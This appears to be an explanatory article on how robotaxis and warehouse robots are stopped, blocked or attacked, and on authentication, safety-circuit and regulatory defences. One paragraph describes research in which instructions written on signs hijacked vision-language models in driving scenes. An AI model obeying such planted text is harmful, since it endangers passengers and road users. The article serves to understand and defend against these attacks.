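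Messages between vehicles could settle these close cases. One car could signal that it will reverse into the gap, and the other could confirm that it will wait and then pass. Companies would need a common message format and a rule for when two cars make the same offer at once. Messages can also get lost, so no car should treat silence as permission to go. Messages also wouldn't help much with human drivers whose cars cannot send them. Each car would still need its own sensors to check that the other was doing what it had signaled.

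Having one owner does not prevent standoffs either, as Waymo's own cars have shown. KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* reports that on 6 December 2025, two Waymos appeared to have hit each other on a dead-end street, and a third coming the other way stopped. The three cars trapped residents' cars behind them. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* reports that the street cleared only after a Waymo employee arrived. A message from the third car might not have got the first two moving, because staying still after a collision is often sensible, as the Cruise case showed.

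Other cases involved no collision. California Insider describes six Waymos that blocked traffic heading for a San Francisco freeway ramp in April 2024, and four that got stuck around an Amazon van that November. Miami New Times reports on a video of two Waymos stopped at a Miami Beach junction while traffic built up behind them. In the summer of 2024, Waymos in a San Francisco parking lot repeatedly honked at one another at night. Waymo had programmed them to honk at cars that reversed too close, and in the lot those cars were usually other Waymos. The company changed the software.

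Most of these accounts come from videos and photographs posted by passengers or bystanders, so they can't show how often robotaxis get stuck. But encounters between robotaxis should increase faster than the fleets do. If robotaxis mix evenly with other cars, about 1 in 10,000 meetings between two cars involves two robotaxis when they make up 1% of the cars on a street, and 1 in 400 when they make up 5%.

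## Can an attacker use the stop and override functions?

Yes, and most of the known cases required no hacking. People have stopped driverless cars by standing in front of them, putting cones on or around them, or booking dozens of rides to one street. Researchers have shown that false signals can stop or misdirect machines. But as of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder taking control of a robotaxi or warehouse robot fleet.

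If a control lets legitimate users stop or redirect a machine, an attacker may be able to use it too. A company can require a password or badge, but a worker may not have time for that when a colleague is trapped under a robot.

### Why anyone can hold a driverless car in place

A driverless car has to stop for a person in its path, and its sensors cannot reliably show whether that person is crossing slowly, asking for help or threatening the passengers. A human driver would stop too, but the person cannot be sure of that. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning researcher, argued in 2018 that this doubt keeps most pedestrians out of traffic. If everyone knows a car will always yield, blocking it carries almost no risk.

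Traffic cones can disable cars for a similar reason. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel published a video urging San Franciscans to disable empty Waymo and Cruise cars by placing cones on their bonnets (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). The campaign, called "Week of Cone", came just before a state regulator's vote on whether to let both companies expand. The group complained that the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles. Cruise replied that the protest had little effect on its fleet but risked causing congestion.

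A man in Denver has used cones more aggressively. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that police link him to at least 30 incidents since Waymo launched there in September 2026. He reportedly blocks the cars with his Toyota and cones, then throws eggs at them. Police have pictures of him and have identified his car, but the district attorney's office said it did not believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage. Officials are still investigating. Waymo says it has had to take cars out of service and pay for cleaning. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) puts the total cost at roughly $2,000, or less than $70 per incident.

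Waymo could not solve this problem by making its cars ignore cones. In May 2026, its cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes where road workers could have been standing. The software would need to tell a road crew's cones from a prankster's, but a single cone in a city street may look the same in both cases.

### When the blocked car has a passenger

In autumn 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. KQED reported that this lasted a few minutes and that the car remained stopped even after the men had moved. It drove on after she contacted Waymo's support staff, who offered to call the police. Waymo called such situations "exceedingly rare" and said it provided about 100,000 rides a week. At that volume, an event that happened once in a million rides would have occurred about every ten weeks.

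Gazetteer SF found no reported case at the time of anyone violently assaulting or robbing a robotaxi passenger, but later incidents came closer. In January 2026, a man punched the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill the three people inside, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). In May, two vandals shattered the windscreen of another Waymo while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that for about ten minutes Watson could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

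A taxi driver might have reversed or driven round the attackers. A company could give passengers a button for this, but a frightened passenger may not notice somebody pressed against the rear bumper, and the Cruise case showed that a moving car can drag a person trapped underneath. A remote worker who can see through every camera can better judge whether the car can leave safely. The worker would still need a way to move the car fast enough. Waymo's tool, which moves a car forward at only 3 km/h, would not help much because most people walk faster.

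Getting out is only sometimes safer. In another San Francisco incident, involving a man with a knife, a bystander said the passengers had stepped out of their Waymo and were then locked out. The doors have to keep attackers out but let the passengers back in, so the car needs a way to recognise who booked it, such as the passenger's phone.

### Fires and mass bookings

On 8 June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people vandalised and burned several Waymo cars. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) reported that five cars were burned, but Gitlin's *Protesters summon, burn Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles after ICE raids* (2025) reported that protesters had summoned and vandalised five cars and set fire to three of them. Waymo told Fortune (2025) that the passengers had got out beforehand and that no riders or employees were harmed.

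Waymo said it did not believe the protests were about the company, and it removed its cars from the area with police guidance, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests* (2025). 404 Media (2025) reported that Waymo also temporarily stopped its cars from driving into downtown Los Angeles. It suspended service in part of San Francisco as well, according to SiliconANGLE's *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations in parts of LA* (2025). Closing an area keeps other cars away from a crowd, but it does not free a car that the crowd has already surrounded. Mollman (2024) described one such car, which a crowd burned in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024.

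If Gitlin's account is right, the protesters used the booking app to bring the cars to them. The following month, a software engineer named Riley Walz used the app for a milder purpose. He gathered 50 people at a long dead-end street in San Francisco, and they all ordered a Waymo at once. Nobody took a ride, and each person paid a $5 no-show fee (SFist, 2025). For about $250, the group caused a pile-up that led Waymo to disable rides until the next morning, according to *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos* (Hong, 2026). Bedigan (2025) says the shutdown affected the immediate area.

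Walz called the prank a "DDoS", short for distributed denial of service, in which many computers overload a website with requests. Similarly, in September 2022, intruders used false orders to send dozens of human drivers for the Russian company Yandex Taxi to one part of Moscow. The weakness is therefore in how a company dispatches its cars, whether or not they have human drivers.

The requests in the San Francisco prank came from ordinary customers, so checking identities would not have stopped it. A limit on how many cars the software sends to one street would have worked better. The limit would also help when a concert ends and hundreds of people request a car in good faith, though some of them would have to walk a few blocks.

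### Attacks on vehicle and robot software

The best-known demonstration of car hacking took place in July 2015, when the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. A journalist who had agreed to the test was driving it on a motorway. They got in through the entertainment system and disabled the transmission, so the car lost speed in traffic. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles to fix the flaw. At first, the pair could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse, but the next year they got past some of these restrictions using a laptop plugged into the car.

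Radio controls for heavy machinery have had simpler weaknesses. In 2019, researchers at the security company Trend Micro tested remote controls from seven manufacturers, the kind operators use to move cranes. They showed that an attacker could record a genuine command and send it again. An attacker could keep a machine stopped by repeating a recorded emergency stop. The researchers did some of these demonstrations on real machines, with the owners' permission.

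A similar command has stopped trains in a real attack. In August 2023, somebody in Poland halted about 20 trains by broadcasting the railway's emergency radio signal. The signal had no authentication, and any train that received it was supposed to brake. Nobody was hurt, but trains run on track that is closed to other traffic, whereas a car that braked on command in a fast motorway lane would have vehicles close behind it.

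Flaws in mobile robots can also let an attacker prevent a stop. A 2020 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, based on work by the security company Alias Robotics, describes one such flaw in several MiR warehouse robots. The safety controller had a default password that anyone could find in manuals. An intruder with access to the robot's network could load an altered program, and the robot might then no longer stop for somebody in its way. It would still navigate normally, so staff might not notice the change before an accident. In 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a notice about five flaws that could have let an intruder take control of Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medicines and linen in hospitals. Neither the entry nor the notice reported an attack.

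Criminals can also stop a warehouse without controlling its robots. In October 2025, ransomware, which encrypts a company's files until it pays, disabled systems at the Japanese office-supplies retailer Askul and halted its orders and shipments.

Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which supplies vehicle software, told Hong that AI now lets attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities far faster. QNX profits when carmakers spend more on security, but the warning is plausible.

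### Misleading signs and sensor signals

An attacker can change what the sensors detect without touching the software. Researchers have known for years that stickers or printed patterns can make image-recognition software misread a road sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested such attacks on cars sold to the public and reported in 2025 that some worked every time on one car's sign recognition, but most were much less successful than earlier laboratory work had suggested.

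One reason was that many of the cars remember a sign after detecting it once. Suppose a car gets 20 looks at a stop sign as it approaches, and a sticker has a 95% chance of hiding the sign each time. If the looks are independent, the sticker has only a 36% chance of working all 20 times. But memory makes fake signs more dangerous. If the software has a 5% chance of accepting a fake at each look, it has a 64% chance of accepting it at least once over 20 looks. Successive looks are not independent, but the trade-off remains. A map can help, because the software can treat a stop sign that appears in the middle of a motorway as probably fake.

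Signs can also mislead software that reads text. In *CHAI*, a 2025 paper on "command hijacking", Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed written instructions in scenes shown to vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. In their driving test, the models followed the planted instruction in about 82% of cases. This laboratory demonstration does not show that any robotaxi on the road would obey such a sign. The finding matters because driverless cars need to read some improvised signs, such as a road crew's handwritten detour notice.

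An attacker can deceive a car's laser scanner by firing laser pulses at it. In 2025, Sato and colleagues reported using specialised equipment on a test course to make obstacles disappear from the scanner data of a car moving at up to 60 km/h. A car that compares its scanner with cameras and radar is harder to fool, but its designer must decide what happens when the sensors disagree. If the car brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by deceiving just one, whereas requiring two sensors to agree lets an attacker hide a real obstacle by blinding enough sensors that fewer than two detect it.

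### Defences that limit the damage

A machine can check that a command is genuine without asking anyone for a password. In a common method, the transmitter and the machine share a secret key:

1. The transmitter gives each command a number, say 41 for a stop.
2. It calculates a short code from the command, the number and the key, and sends the code along with the command.
3. The machine repeats the calculation. If the codes differ, it rejects the command.
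4. It also rejects any number it has already received, so somebody who records command 41 cannot use it again.

This takes milliseconds. It prevents the forgery and replay that Trend Micro demonstrated, but not the misuse of a stolen transmitter or an employee's account.

A separate safety circuit also limits an intruder, because it would still stop the robot even if the intruder controlled its route planner. But the MiR flaw shows that a separate controller isn't enough if someone can reprogram it over the same network. A manufacturer could require a technician to plug in a cable or turn a key on the robot before changing the safety program.

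Limits on remote workers have the same purpose. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey warns that remote assistance from abroad may fall outside US cybersecurity rules. The Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) asked the Department of Transportation to investigate, arguing that foreign workers might make reckless decisions without facing the consequences. Neither document gives an example of deliberate misuse. An intruder could also steal the account of a worker in the US, so the commands an account can give matter more than where its owner works.

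If an intruder took over one of the roughly 70 Waymo worker accounts active at a time, they would answer about one in 70 requests, assuming requests are spread evenly. The intruder could not steer a car, but could give wrong answers like the one in Austin. A second opinion from another worker would block this attack as well as catch honest mistakes about school buses. Tesla's workers can drive cars remotely, so its limit of 16 km/h is an important protection. A car at that speed has about a tenth of the kinetic energy it would have at 50 km/h. The car itself must enforce the limit, because an intruder could bypass one that exists only in the office software.

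A local stop has to work without the network. If a robot's red button sends a message to a central server, an intruder who disables the server also disables the button. A button wired into the robot's own safety circuit avoids this problem.

Logs help investigators find out who sent a command and whether the machine rejected it. They should be stored where an intruder who controls the machine cannot erase them. But records do not stop an attack, and victims may not be able to get them. Barmann reports that Waymo refused to give Watson the video of the attack on the car, and that the police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

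### What the cybersecurity rules require

| Rule | What it applies to | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | New cars, vans, lorries and buses in countries that apply it; all new ones in the EU since July 2024 | The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity, must assess and reduce each vehicle type's risks, and must monitor attacks and report on them at least once a year |
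| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | The engineering of electronic systems in road vehicles; voluntary | Engineers analyse threats and manage risks from the first design until the vehicle goes out of use |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most products with software sold in the EU, including warehouse robots, but not cars that Regulation 155 already covers | Secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, and security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years |

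Carmakers often use the ISO/SAE standard to show that they meet Regulation 155. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours of learning about the problem. The act's ban on insecure defaults addresses flaws such as MiR's published password, and the EU Machinery Regulation requires protection against tampering with safety software.

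The United States does not apply Regulation 155, although most of the robotaxis in the cases above operate there. Hong reports that California requires companies to show that they can monitor and update their fleets safely and that they follow federal cybersecurity guidance. The mass booking happened despite these rules, as Hong points out, but that isn't strong evidence against them, because nobody broke into anything. Cybersecurity rules mainly protect a machine's software and data, so they do little to prevent someone from stopping a car with a traffic cone.

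All three rules in the table require manufacturers to assess the risks but let them decide how hard it should be to stop a machine.

### Does a stop command need authentication if a restart does?

Access checks make sense when they prevent more harm by blocking false commands than they cause by delaying genuine ones. Whether a check makes sense can therefore differ between stopping and restarting the same machine.

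If stopping a warehouse's robots required a code that took three seconds to enter, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel another 4.5 metres in that time. Without a code, anyone in the building could stop the robots as a prank. If this happened 100 times a year at a site with 50 robots, and each stop halted all of them for five minutes, the site would lose about 417 robot-hours. That is about 0.1% of the year's total for robots that run day and night, a loss worth accepting for a button that works immediately. The international standard for emergency stops also requires the function to be available at all times, which a forgotten code would prevent.

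Restarting a machine carries the opposite risks from stopping it. A false restart could crush a technician, while a delay of 30 seconds does almost no harm. The machine should therefore check who is restarting it, and somebody should check that the area is clear. An access check does not replace lockout, because an intruder could use a stolen password.

| Command | Harm if it is false | Harm if a check delays it | Suitable check |
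|---|---|---|---|
| Button on a robot or wall | Robots stand still for some minutes | Somebody may be crushed | None |
| Radio stop for one machine | The machine stands still, perhaps repeatedly | Somebody may be crushed | An automatic code from the transmitter, with no password |
| Network stop for a whole robotaxi fleet | Thousands of cars stop, some in dangerous places | The cars keep driving into a danger | Automatic code, named sender and limits on where cars stop |
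| Restart | Somebody may be crushed | Work resumes later | Named person and a clear area |

The fleet-wide stop needs the strictest check of the three stop commands because an attacker could send it from anywhere and affect every car at once. In California's emergency zones, for example, the official's message goes to the company, which can verify the sender before it redirects its cars. The two-minute limit leaves time for this check. A firefighter standing beside one car should not have to wait as long.

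Even a perfect check cannot prevent every false stop over radio. Many radio-controlled machines stop when they lose contact with the transmitter, because the operator may no longer be able to stop them. Somebody who jams the signal can therefore stop the machine without forging a command. A designer could let the machine keep moving briefly after losing contact, but it would not respond if the operator pressed stop during that time. A few seconds of movement may be acceptable for a warehouse robot with its own scanner and a wired stop button. A crane with a load above people should stop at once, even though this makes it easier to sabotage.
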